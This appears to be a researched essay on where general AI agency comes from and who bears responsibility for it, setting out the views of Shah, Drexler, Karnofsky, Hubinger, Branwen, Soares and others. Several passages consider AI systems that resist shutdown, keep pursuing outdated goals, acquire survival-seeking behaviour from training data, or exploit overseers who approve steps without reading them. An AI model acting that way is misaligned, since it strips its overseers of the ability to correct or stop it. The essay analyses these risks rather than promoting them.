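# Who Is Responsible for Building General AI Agents

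## What general agency means and why its origin matters

A general AI agent is a software system that pursues goals across many kinds of task with little human direction. The agents that companies now sell mostly run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The same model can serve as a chatbot or as an agent, depending on the access and instructions it is given. For example, the owner of a small firm might ask a chatbot how to prepare for a trade fair. It lists flights and hotels and drafts some code for a sign-up page, but she has to act on the answer herself. If she instead gives the same model her browser, her company card and access to her website, and tells it to have everything ready by tomorrow, it can work as an agent. Over the next day it books the flights, orders the banners, writes and publishes the page, and tries again when a payment fails,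 while she is busy with other things.

The change has mostly been in the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act in a loop, with memory, tools and permissions. The scaffold writes prompts for the model, turns the model's output into commands that a browser or another program can execute, and feeds the results back. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer et al., 2024) traces the current interest in agents to 2023, when small open-source projects such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped language models in scaffolds. Those early agents usually got stuck, but they made the step from producing text to taking actions look much smaller than people had thought.

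People disagree about what the origin of general agency means for responsibility. If general agents exist only because companies choose to build them, those companies are the decisive actors, and a government can license, limit or forbid autonomy as it would any other product feature. If agency comes with capability, responsibility begins earlier, with the decision to train capable models.

### Five properties that come apart

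Writers on AI do not agree on where agency starts. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the field's standard textbook, define an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through effectors, which includes a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as varying in degree along seven dimensions, including planning and learning. A sponge larva has a little agency, since it can swim towards light and find a place to settle on a reef. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. General agency is the much more demanding capacity to pursue goals over many steps and across many kinds of task, while choosing the means oneself.

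Capability is how well a system performs tasks, while autonomy is how far people permit it, and set it up, to act without their involvement. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) illustrate the difference in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* with two versions of an example that use the same model, tools and request. A user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. In the first version, she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises a report when she clicks a button. In the second, the agent drafts the plan, carries it out and asks for her comments, and she may be unable to take control.

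Companies already use this separation. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from ExxonMobil, rates each agent once for what it can do and once for what the company allows it to do. It describes a data-engineering agent, already in use, that the company deliberately held to a lower level of permission despite its high capability rating. The paper compares this agent to an employee who could do a job alone but still has to ask first. Capability still limits permission in this scheme, since it makes no sense to authorise an agent to run a workflow it cannot plan.

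An agent can also have a lot of autonomy and little capability. At a workshop in May 2024, Toner and colleagues told an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular branch library in Washington. The agent was free to do everything the errand required, but it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, using the example of an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It can run unsupervised in the background all day, but it can only do arithmetic. An agent with a browser and a code interpreter has far more agency, but less autonomy if it stops to consult its user. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space", the range of things its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy in deciding how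 to act.

Generality is the range of different kinds of task that a system can handle. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) scores four systems from 0 to 5 on generality and three other properties. One of the other three is efficacy, which combines how much a system can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter to people.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
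|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These scores are two authors' judgements of systems that are now old, so a one-point difference is weak evidence, but the overall pattern does not depend on differences that small. AlphaGo has the same autonomy as Claude with tools but can play only one game. The Waymo car pursues goals as complex as Claude's, with less supervision, but can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 is as general as Claude but cannot act outside the conversation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel add that the same model may have very different profiles depending on its scaffold and the environment in which people deploy it.

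Goal-directedness is the degree to which the best explanation of a system's behaviour is that it selects actions to reach an outcome. It is easy to confuse with success. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, pull the two apart with a ratio:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the average score a system gets on a task, R₀ is the average score from acting at random, and R* is the best average the system's own abilities would allow. A goal-directedness of 1 means the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than acting at random. Everitt and colleagues use tasks that involve stacking blocks. Suppose random choices produce a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and a model that could reach 17 by measuring as carefully as it can reaches only 16. Its goal-directedness is 0.5. A less capable model that also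 reaches 16, but could do no better, scores 1. When the tests were run in early 2025, most models fell short of full goal-directedness. The models estimated a block's height reasonably well when that was the whole task and much worse when it was one step in a larger task.

Any such measure has to specify a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that definitions based on behaviour count too many things as goal-directed. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, so a definition that compares the mouse with the best possible cheese-seeker counts the mouse as a cheese-seeker too. (In the ratio above, the top and the bottom both become zero.) Whether the mouse has a goal then depends on what the observer is willing to count as a goal.

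Autonomy causes even more trouble, because the choice of definition can decide the dispute over responsibility in advance. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define it as the capacity to act without external direction. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that several writers follow Russell and Norvig, for whom a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. In both of these senses, autonomy tends to grow as systems learn more, and no regulator can simply withhold it. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a permission, which somebody always chooses to grant. Published evaluations blur this distinction, since most of them rely on capability benchmarks to measure autonomy, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The permission sense is better for assigning responsibility because it leaves open whether the underlying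 capacity was created on purpose, which is the question in dispute.

### Developer, deployer and user

At least three parties shape what an agent does. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the company or person that configures an agent and puts it to use, and so decides what the agent may do without asking. The user is the person who gives the agent its task. In practice more parties are involved. IMDA also lists platform providers, tool providers and the firms that build applications, and it points out that one organisation may fill several of these roles. OpenAI did so when it trained a model to operate a computer and sold it as an agent called Operator. Feng and colleagues use "developer" differently, for whoever builds the agent, so a choice that they assign to developers may in practice belong to a deployer.

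The law has long dealt with one person acting for another, but mostly in arrangements between two parties. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent adds a third party, the developer, who sets safeguards and limits on what the agent will do.

*Agentic AI* (2025) raises the case of an agent that books a non-refundable flight for its user. She might complain if she had only wanted to see the options. Complaints of this kind seem typical. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that they objected to unauthorised action rather than to incorrect output.

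Who is responsible for the ticket depends on what "responsible" means. Causal responsibility concerns who contributed to the outcome. The developer trained a model that treats "sort out my trip" as an order to buy, the deployer let it use a card without a confirmation step, and the user gave a vague instruction. None of this implies blame, since the same three parties also caused the trips that went well. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats causal responsibility as a question that can be settled without first deciding whether the outcome was good or bad.

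Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, which depends on what each party knew or should have known and what else it could have done. Legal responsibility concerns whom the law will punish or order to pay. Under a negligence rule, a party is liable only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it is liable for harm it caused even if it was careful. Toner and colleagues expect contract, tort, agency, criminal and insurance law all to play some part.

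Moral and legal responsibility often differ. A travel firm might owe a customer a refund under a contract even though nobody behaved badly. A developer might deserve blame for a careless release but owe nothing, because its terms of service pass the risk to the customer. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* describes terms like these, under which users who agree become responsible for safe use and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs.

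There may also be harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed, because no one could have foreseen or controlled what the machine did. Philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* argues that agents create such a gap because they can affect the world but lack personhood and liability. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) rejects the idea, arguing that AI systems receive their purposes from outside, that their behavior results mainly from design decisions, and that talk of independent agency draws attention away from the companies and authorities that build, buy and run them.

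The origin of agency matters financially because it bears on liability. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that the more independent agency people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it, and *Agentic AI* notes that developers can distance themselves from a bad outcome by saying the system acted autonomously. The strength of that defence depends on the company's account of where the autonomy came from. A company can hardly use autonomy that it built in on purpose as an excuse, but it has at least a partial excuse if it found the autonomy in a model trained for something else.

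### The argument for holding the builders responsible

Spelled out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. General agency arises only by design. No system acquires it unless somebody sets out to build it.
2. Few organisations are able to build it.
3. Those organisations have workable alternatives.
4. Whoever knowingly creates a risk that they could have avoided answers for the harm that follows.
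5. Therefore these organisations bear the main responsibility for general agents, and governments can treat autonomy as a choice.

The closest published version is *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025). He locates the danger in systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He attributes the race towards them to a few very large companies, and denies that the outcome is inevitable. He wants strict liability for developers of such systems, and recommends "tool AI" instead, meaning controllable AI without that combination. In the stricter sense of the term, tool AI answers, predicts or proposes, and leaves the acting to people. Aguirre's definition also includes competent agents, as long as they are narrow and controllable.

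The argument depends most on the claim about design. To build agency on purpose, a developer would mostly use agentic training, which means training a model on multi-step tasks with tools, usually by rewarding completed tasks, and would add a scaffold. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that intelligence alone does not make a system pursue goals. If he is wrong, the decisive step is training capable models, whatever their developers intend them for. Chai and Railton give a reason to think he might be wrong. They argue that acting is one of the main ways to learn, and they cite AlphaZero, which reached championship level at chess and Go by playing against itself. Agency would then be part of how systems become intelligent. Developers would still have a duty, but a licence for agent products would come too late to enforce it. Deployers would still have some control, because they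 can refuse to give a model a credit card whatever it has become able to do.

Suppose instead that general agency does need a builder, but that almost anyone can be one. AutoGPT came from hobbyists, not a large laboratory. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal. They concede that a user could turn even this into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a scaffold carry out the answers. In that case, responsibility spreads to whoever wraps the model in a scaffold, and the model's developer starts to look like a component supplier. Regulators then have to watch many deployers and users instead of a handful of firms. A narrower version of the premise might survive, because training the underlying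 model remains expensive. Aguirre estimated that the leading models of early 2025 took roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. General agents would therefore still depend on a few companies, at least until those companies publish their models for anyone to download.

The alternatives include Aguirre's tool AI, the Scientist AI, and small models for bounded tasks. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that the permissible actions of these small models may be easier to specify, test and audit. But some jobs seem to need an agent. Chai and Railton give the example of a driverless taxi: no passenger could specify every manoeuvre in advance, and the car has to brake without consulting anyone. A system that leaves the acting to people cannot do that job, but a narrow agent can, and Aguirre's wider version of tool AI would allow one. The premise that builders could have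 avoided the risk is harder to defend where a job needs both independence and breadth, as the trade-fair errands did. If much of what people want from AI is like that, builders could have avoided the risk only by giving up the benefit, and how much blame they deserve depends on how large the benefit was. It also matters who has the alternative, because an industry that could agree to stop at tools is in a different position from a single company whose rivals are going ahead.

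The principle about avoidable risk is a moral one, and no discovery about AI will prove or refute it. Car makers knowingly sell machines that kill people, yet society holds the driver responsible for most crashes. If agents resemble cars in this respect, deployers and users would bear the main responsibility even if every factual premise were true. According to IMDA, organisations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* gives the end user final responsibility for having used the service.

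Even if all four premises hold, the claim that developers bear the "main" responsibility needs a separate argument. A developer can be responsible for a risk it created without being more responsible than the deployer who removed the confirmation step. Ranking them requires comparing what each knew and what each could have prevented. The claim that governments can limit autonomy needs less support, because it does not depend on anyone being to blame. It requires that an identifiable party decides how much autonomy an agent gets, and that governments can enforce the law against that party.

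## The view that general agency is built on purpose

On this view, a highly capable AI system need not pursue goals of its own, and if one does, it is because of what people chose to build. Its defenders do not say that general agents are impossible or even unlikely. Rohin Shah, who supplied the mathematical part of the case in essays from 2018 and 2019, thought that people would probably build goal-directed systems by default but could do otherwise.

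### Mathematics does not supply the goals

Shah was answering an argument common in writing on AI risk. Someone whose preferences go in a circle will pay a penny to swap her apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She ends up with an apple again, but three cents poorer. According to this argument, a superintelligent system would not let people exploit it like this, so its preferences must be consistent. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number. A superintelligence would therefore be a maximiser, and one with a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic.

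Shah accepts the theorem but denies that it tells anyone how such a system will behave. Take any system at all. Let h stand for everything that has happened so far and a for an action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the system would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can be defined so that a system gets the top score at every step, whatever it does. Shah's example is a robot that twitches because a random number generator drives its motors. The robot maximises such a function perfectly, and nobody can exploit it because it wants nothing. It also will not gather resources to protect its future twitching. If maximising utility in this sense describes the robot as well as it describes a ruthless planner, it cannot be what makes the planner dangerous.

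Critics have called this a trick, because the function scores whole histories, including the system's own actions, while the worry was about AI that cares how the world turns out. Shah answers that someone then has to explain why the AI would care about that. There are good explanations. For instance, developers may train a system by grading outcomes, which would weed out any system that trades in circles. Shah doesn't object to this kind of explanation, but it depends on what developers do rather than on the theorem. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) replies that the demand for consistency still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. If Grace is right, designers would have to work against that pressure to avoid building goal-directed systems, which is harder than on Shah's view, but they would still have a choice.

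Builders' responsibility depends on whether a superintelligence has to be goal-directed. If it had to be for mathematical reasons, they could only try to give it a good goal. But if goal-directedness is a design choice, they can look for a design that does the same work without it, and others can ask why they didn't look.

### Why people might build goal-directed systems anyway

The simplest reason to build general agents is that people want help with their goals. Shah points out that this only requires the person and the AI together to be goal-directed. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only as far as that evening. He does not present this as safe, since a very powerful system could do a great deal of damage in a day. The arrangement also becomes harder to maintain as AI improves, because once the AI is much more intelligent than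 the person, she does best to delegate most decisions to it.

Pursuing a goal is also one of the few known ways for AI to find solutions that no person would have thought of, such as AlphaGo's 37th move against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Shah considered this a good argument. To get the same benefit, he suggested AI that reasons as people do but for much longer, and AI that stays uncertain about what people want and asks them when the possibilities diverge.

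He gave less weight to the fact that every intelligent creature we know of has goals, because evolution produced all of them, so they are close to a single case. He was also unimpressed by the idea that goals make a system predictable, in the way we can predict that Magnus Carlsen will win a chess game without predicting his moves. It seemed odd to him to build something dangerous to make the danger easier to foresee.

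One of Shah's replies now looks weak. He doubted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding results, would produce AI that could handle very long tasks, because he thought a system would have to go through many complete stints as chief executive to learn to run a company this way. He later thought the method was more likely to work, and that powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed. This change doesn't affect his mathematical point, and it even supports the claim that developers put the goals there, but it makes the alternatives seem less like the natural course of events.

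Those alternatives included AI that follows human norms, AI that accepts correction, and AI that imitates a person, taking up and dropping aims as she does. A critic objected to the last of these because copying a goal-directed person in an unfamiliar situation means working out what would serve her goal, which is itself goal-directed reasoning. Shah thought imitation was still different in an important way, because an imitator that is unsure what she would do has a reason to check with her, and less reason to protect itself or collect resources for itself. He claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule these systems out, not that he knew how to build them. That is enough to justify research, but a regulator who wanted to require such a design would need one that worked.

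### General capability from many services

Eric Drexler (2019) proposed a fuller alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence*, in which AI could become able to do everything without any one system being a general agent. He describes AI in terms of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. A service typically delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. His main example is translation. A translation system would improve if it knew more psychology, history and chemistry, and its knowledge could grow to a superhuman level, but it would still only take in one text and produce another.

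Drexler uses "comprehensive AI services" to mean the state in which such services cover nearly every task, including developing new services. General intelligence is then a property of the whole collection. A client who needs something new asks the development services for it, and they design, test and release a stable product. Driverless cars already work a little like this: the cars send in driving data, a central process trains better software, and the cars download it, so no car has to rewrite itself. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler included agents in this scheme as useful products of diverse kinds, with no central role.

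Drexler argued that AI can improve AI without becoming a self-improving agent. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network designs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. If AI can take over human tasks one after another, it can take over these, and progress can accelerate without a single agent at its centre. Drexler also rejected the belief that general agents would be too valuable to resist. He argued that people want cars driven, patients cared for and spacecraft designed, and that no particular service needs every competence at once.

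He also doubted that competition would force people to hand over their largest decisions. Quick reactions are an advantage in markets and on battlefields, so people will give up tactical control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes but depend less on speed, so a person has time to judge the advice.

The claim about value is the weaker of the two. Someone who wants to be rich might pay a great deal for an agent they could tell to earn money by any legal means it could find. With a catalogue of services, they would have to work out what to order.

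Drexler's picture has been fairly accurate as a forecast. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him in the newsletter Import AI (2026) with seeing, before ChatGPT, that powerful AI would first arrive as a set of improving services and not as an inscrutable independent agent. But Drexler had imagined that specialised systems would provide these specialised services, whereas one general model can translate, write code and answer medical questions.

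### Selection without a struggle to survive

In *The Resource Frame*, a later essay that he revised in January 2026, Drexler disputes the intuition that anything intelligent enough will want to stay alive. He contrasts the view of AI as a creature with the view of AI as a resource that people can shape, combine and direct. He argues that the creature view comes from evolution. Every living thing descends from organisms that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation comes before everything else it can do. AI developers select the parameters that do well on training tasks, the network designs that learn efficiently and the data that leads to the behaviour they want, but they don't select for the system's own survival. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency" by default, meaning that a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or a role. He compares this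 to dairy cattle, which people bred for milk and docility at the expense of their fitness in the wild.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. Drexler agrees, but stresses that the argument applies only to systems that act on such goals, not to those that can merely reason about them.

*The Resource Frame* grants that survival-seeking behaviour can still appear. Language models learn from the writing of people who want to live and to have power, and they can reproduce those patterns when the context calls for them. Some training methods and product designs could have a similar effect. The paper calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on conditions that people can change. This is a real concession, because the view treats general agency as a deliberate choice. Agency that comes from the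 training data is avoidable in principle, but nobody built it on purpose, and a developer who failed to notice it looks careless.

Drexler also thinks his opponents carry the heavier burden of proof. They have to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he only has to show that some designs do not. This is logically correct, but a government deciding where to intervene needs to know what usually happens when companies train capable models with the methods they actually use.

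### Autonomy as a separate decision

Feng and colleagues consider an agent that already exists. They argue that its developer can set its autonomy independently of its capability, and they object to treating autonomy as an inevitable result of growing capability. The five versions of their research agent use the same model and tools, but they range from one whose user directs the work to one whose user can only watch the agent or switch it off.

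The best-supported part of this view is that somebody chooses how far an agent may act alone. The owner of one data-engineering agent, for example, deliberately gave it less permission than its abilities would have allowed. This claim is also the most modest part of the view, because it leaves open whether anyone chose to give the model a capacity for general agency.

Some of the cases in Feng and colleagues show that capability also affects how much protection a low autonomy setting gives. One agent can earn money by itself, while another can't succeed until its user clicks to approve a step. The second is nominally less autonomous, but the risks are similar because clicking is so easy. People who approve things all day stop reading them, and an agent whose aims conflicted with theirs could take advantage of that. The agent also has to recognise which of its actions are serious enough to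 ask about.

### The service that coordinates the others

The absence of a theorem is not enough for this view to support the argument about responsibility. Developers must also be able to train very capable models without producing general agents, and their alternatives must do most of what customers want at a competitive price. The limits on autonomy must also hold once the system is in use.

Drexler's scheme is weakest when a job needs many services at once. The owner preparing for a trade fair can get flights, banners and a web page from separate bounded services, but something has to break her request into parts, pick the services, notice that a payment has failed and find a way round it. Whatever does this is pursuing a goal over many steps and several kinds of task, and choosing the means, so it has general agency and the services are its tools. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence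 Research Institute, raised this objection to Drexler's scheme, arguing that either the separate services miss what makes intelligence powerful, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to recreate the whole problem.

Drexler's own descriptions lend this some support. He writes that a complete set of services would include one that coordinates the rest behind a seamless interface, and that the set would reproduce the behaviour people hope for from a well-behaved general agent. His later essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, describes general cores that link and coordinate specialised components.

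He replies that coordination is one more service, and that a well-integrated system need not act as a single agent with a single aim, since its components can have different aims. Developers can test the components separately and set some of them to criticise or compete with others. *The Resource Frame* adds a division of labour borrowed from large organisations. Some models draft plans, people choose between them, other models carry out the chosen plan with limited authority and a limited budget, and a further set of models checks the results. There is no limit on how intelligent the planning models can be, because no plan is carried out until someone adopts it.

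That is a good answer to the fear of one system with a will of its own, but it is less effective against the simpler complaint. If the owner has to compare plans and approve one, she loses some of the time the system was supposed to free for other things. If she lets the coordinator choose, she has a general agent with a spending limit. Drexler concedes that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that more study is needed on how to keep interacting services from behaving like an agent.

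Events have also weakened one of Drexler's supporting arguments. In 2019 he thought that packing every ability into one agent would be harder than coordinating many narrower systems. In 2023 he accepted that language models had undercut this argument significantly, though not decisively, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed. Building a coordinator now takes little more than a general model and a scaffold, so whether it only proposes actions or also carries them out depends largely on what it is permitted to do. Drexler still sees no compelling practical need for agents that act on open-ended goals of their own, but he expected people to build them unless somebody actively prevented it, because so many people wanted to.

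## The view that agency comes with capability

Some of Drexler's opponents think that a sufficiently capable system will be an agent whatever its makers intended. They rely on three claims, often in the same essay. The by-product claim is that training a model on hard tasks can produce goal-directed computation that nobody specified. The necessity claim is that no system can solve certain hard problems without choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. The pressure claim is that customer demand and competition make agents too attractive for developers to forgo. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) makes similar distinctions. It separately discusses how useful agents are, which techniques are available to developers, and agency as a by-product of sophistication.

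Only the by-product and necessity claims conflict with the idea that general agency has to be designed. The pressure claim is about why people would design it.

### The proposal of tool AI

Much of this literature replies to *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, by Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hoped to work out a goal that would be safe to give to a superintelligence. Karnofsky thought any such attempt would probably end in disaster, and that AI did not need a goal of this kind.

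Karnofsky distinguished agents from tools. Both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool describes it to a person, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. If programmers can separate calculating an action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step. Karnofsky believed that nearly all software already allowed this, and he expected general AI to allow it too.

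He also considered the objection that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He answered that a programmer who did so would be deliberately ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such people. He once guessed that this distinction between tools and agents explained why so few AI experts were worried. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he reported that he had given up this guess, though that does not mean he gave up the proposal.

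The proposal works best for software whose steps programmers wrote themselves. A neural network learns its steps in training, so its programmers may be unable to tell where the calculation ends or whether it already includes something that pursues a goal.

### Goals as a by-product of training

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, asked when training might produce a model with goals that nobody specified. They accept, much as Shah argued with his twitching robot, that even a bottle cap maximises a function that gives the highest score to whatever the cap does. They therefore define an optimiser by how it works inside, as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because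 only its designer did any searching.

Training is also a search for internal numbers that improve a network's score on some task. The result may be no more than a large collection of rules of thumb, but it might also be a network that itself searches, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and picking the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser; a plainer name is "learned optimiser". The programmers do not choose its objective, which only has to have led to good scores during training. Suppose a system learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and its training scores would be the same either way.

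Whether training favours a learned optimiser depends on the task. A few rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses, so a network has no use for search. Hubinger and colleagues expect search to pay off when situations are too varied for training to prepare a response to each. They express this with a simple model, in which the total effort that goes into getting one kind of situation right is:

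(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total effort spent on training, and N is the number of different kinds of situation. Each time it runs, the network does an amount x of its own searching, and f(x) is the training effort needed to produce a network that can search that much. The rest of the training effort goes into rules of thumb, spread evenly over the N kinds of situation.

For example, suppose P is 1,000, and producing a network that can contribute 10 of its own by searching uses 500 of it. With 10 kinds of situation, rules alone give 100 for each, while the searching network gets only 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 kinds, rules alone give 1 for each, while the searching network gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Training that selects for performance would then select for search, even if nobody asked for it. Its authors call the model a toy, and it assumes that every kind of situation needs completely different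 behaviour, which is rarely true.

They add two other reasons. The first is that training tends to favour simple solutions, and a general method for getting through mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. The second is that predicting people may require a network to represent how people pursue their aims, and the network could reuse that machinery to pursue aims itself. This matters for language models, which learn by predicting what people write.

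All this makes learned search plausible but does not show that it is common. Hubinger and colleagues thought that the systems of 2019 certainly did not produce dangerous learned optimisers, and that the conditions for producing them were very poorly understood. Learned search also falls well short of general agency, since a network could search for a good chess move and do nothing else. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes a model that writes an excellent business plan because someone asked for one from a system that makes plans to advance its own objectives.

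Developers would also keep some control if agency were a by-product of capability. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training systems on narrow tasks and combining them, and cite Drexler's proposal for AI services as a way to do this while staying competitive. So even an unplanned goal can be traced to a decision about what to train on.

### Copying someone who has goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, objected to Shah's idea of AI that imitates a person. A system might learn to copy an experienced event organiser and then face a flooded venue on the morning of a fair. If nothing like this happened in its training, it has to work out for itself how to get the fair open, as the organiser would. A system that can't do this will be useless when its owner needs it most, and looks more like a tool than an agent.

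Shah replied that people are not entirely goal-directed, so a system that copied them would not be either, and he thought this alone was enough to support his claim. He also thought the goal would not really belong to the system. If the organiser gives up on the fair and goes on holiday, a good imitator gives up on it too. He therefore expected an imitator to be less inclined than a person to protect itself or gather resources.

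This works only if the system keeps learning from her. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that a model that has finished training might keep pursuing her old goal after she had moved to a new one, and Shah agreed. He also admitted that imitation, as developers then practised it, would extrapolate unpredictably. If a system trained this way found a new source of money, it might take the money, leave it alone or burn it.

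Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, offer a more confident defence. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human. They also consider whether a goal-directed part of the imitator, such as one that directs its attention, could take over the whole system. They argue that it probably wouldn't try, because its choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to, and the simplest theory it could form of their effects would therefore not include the outside world.

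Their argument is about extinction and is compatible with the by-product claim. A good imitation of someone who can organise trade fairs, sue a supplier and retrain as a nurse would have general agency, even if it were no more dangerous than that person. It could still make mistakes, such as buying the wrong tickets, and someone would have to answer for them. The developer could truthfully say that it had only trained a model to predict what people do.

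### Whether hard problems require an agent

The writer Gwern Branwen makes the necessity claim about intelligence itself. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that an agent can always match a tool by choosing only to answer, and can do better wherever acting helps. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting wastes time.

Branwen counts choosing what to learn from as acting, and this choice can greatly reduce the number of tests a system needs. Suppose a chemical becomes unstable above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and a system has to find that temperature to within about one degree. It would need something like a thousand tests if the temperatures were chosen at random. If it can choose each test, it can start at 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the result, and find the answer in about ten. He finds similar advantages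 when a network chooses which part of an input to focus on or how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo reached professional level by predicting human moves, but became superhuman only after it played games against itself.

The essay makes a good case that choosing improves learning. It is less convincing about general agency, because it counts so many things as actions. A translation program that chooses which words in a sentence to focus on is acting in Branwen's sense, but it is hardly a general agent. A developer might also let a system learn by trial and error and then sell it as a tool. On data, Karnofsky answered that a tool can recommend an experiment and let a person decide whether to run it, which is slower but possible. Branwen himself calls learning from rewards a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch, though he thinks it is the least bad way to learn to control something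 complex.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares focus on what a system has to do to succeed. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they ask whether AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persisting through setbacks, changing its plans and devising its own experiments. They answer "possibly", because a fairly simple drug might be enough. They think curing cancer is more likely to require an agent, and they are fairly sure that curing ageing would. So they do not claim that all capability brings agency. A model could be superb at answering questions and still fall below the level of capability at which they expect agency.

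Soares had put the point more strongly in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). Critics of his institute had observed that language models didn't seem to want anything. Soares replied that the models were also bad at long projects, and that these were two descriptions of the same fact. By "wanting" he means only that a system keeps returning to a target whatever gets in its way. People might start to say that a blender wanted apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples. A long project in an unpredictable world is full of obstacles, so a system that reliably completes such projects must want things in this sense.

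Soares calls this almost a tautology, which makes it hard to deny but also limits what follows from it. An agent that tries again when a payment fails is persistent about booking a flight, but it would not necessarily resist if its owner cancelled the trip. Soares fears that it would, because a system that excels at removing obstacles would see a person trying to shut it down as another obstacle. The outcome depends on whether the system treats the owner's instruction as an obstacle to its task or as a change to the task, and the definition of wanting doesn't settle that. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, reviewing Soares's essay, noted that a system might want to finish a project and also want to act with integrity, as people can, and that the second want might be stronger.

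Byrnes added that people could keep a person in the loop. This revives Shah's suggestion that only the combination of person and AI needs to be goal-directed. The AI could supply the plans and the owner the persistence, by asking for a new plan whenever the last one failed. That would be tedious but workable for a trade fair, and hopelessly slow for a research programme with thousands of setbacks a day. The slowness is a reason to prefer an agent, but it doesn't prove that only an agent could do the job, so here the necessity claim starts to turn into the pressure claim.

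### Pressure from customers and rivals

Branwen's economic argument is separate from his argument about intelligence. Suppose a trading decision takes ten seconds, five for the software and five for the person who checks it. If the software becomes ten times faster, the decision still takes five and a half seconds, about 90% of which is spent on the person's check. However fast the software gets, the firm can't more than double its speed while she checks each decision. The firm therefore gains more from removing her as the AI improves.

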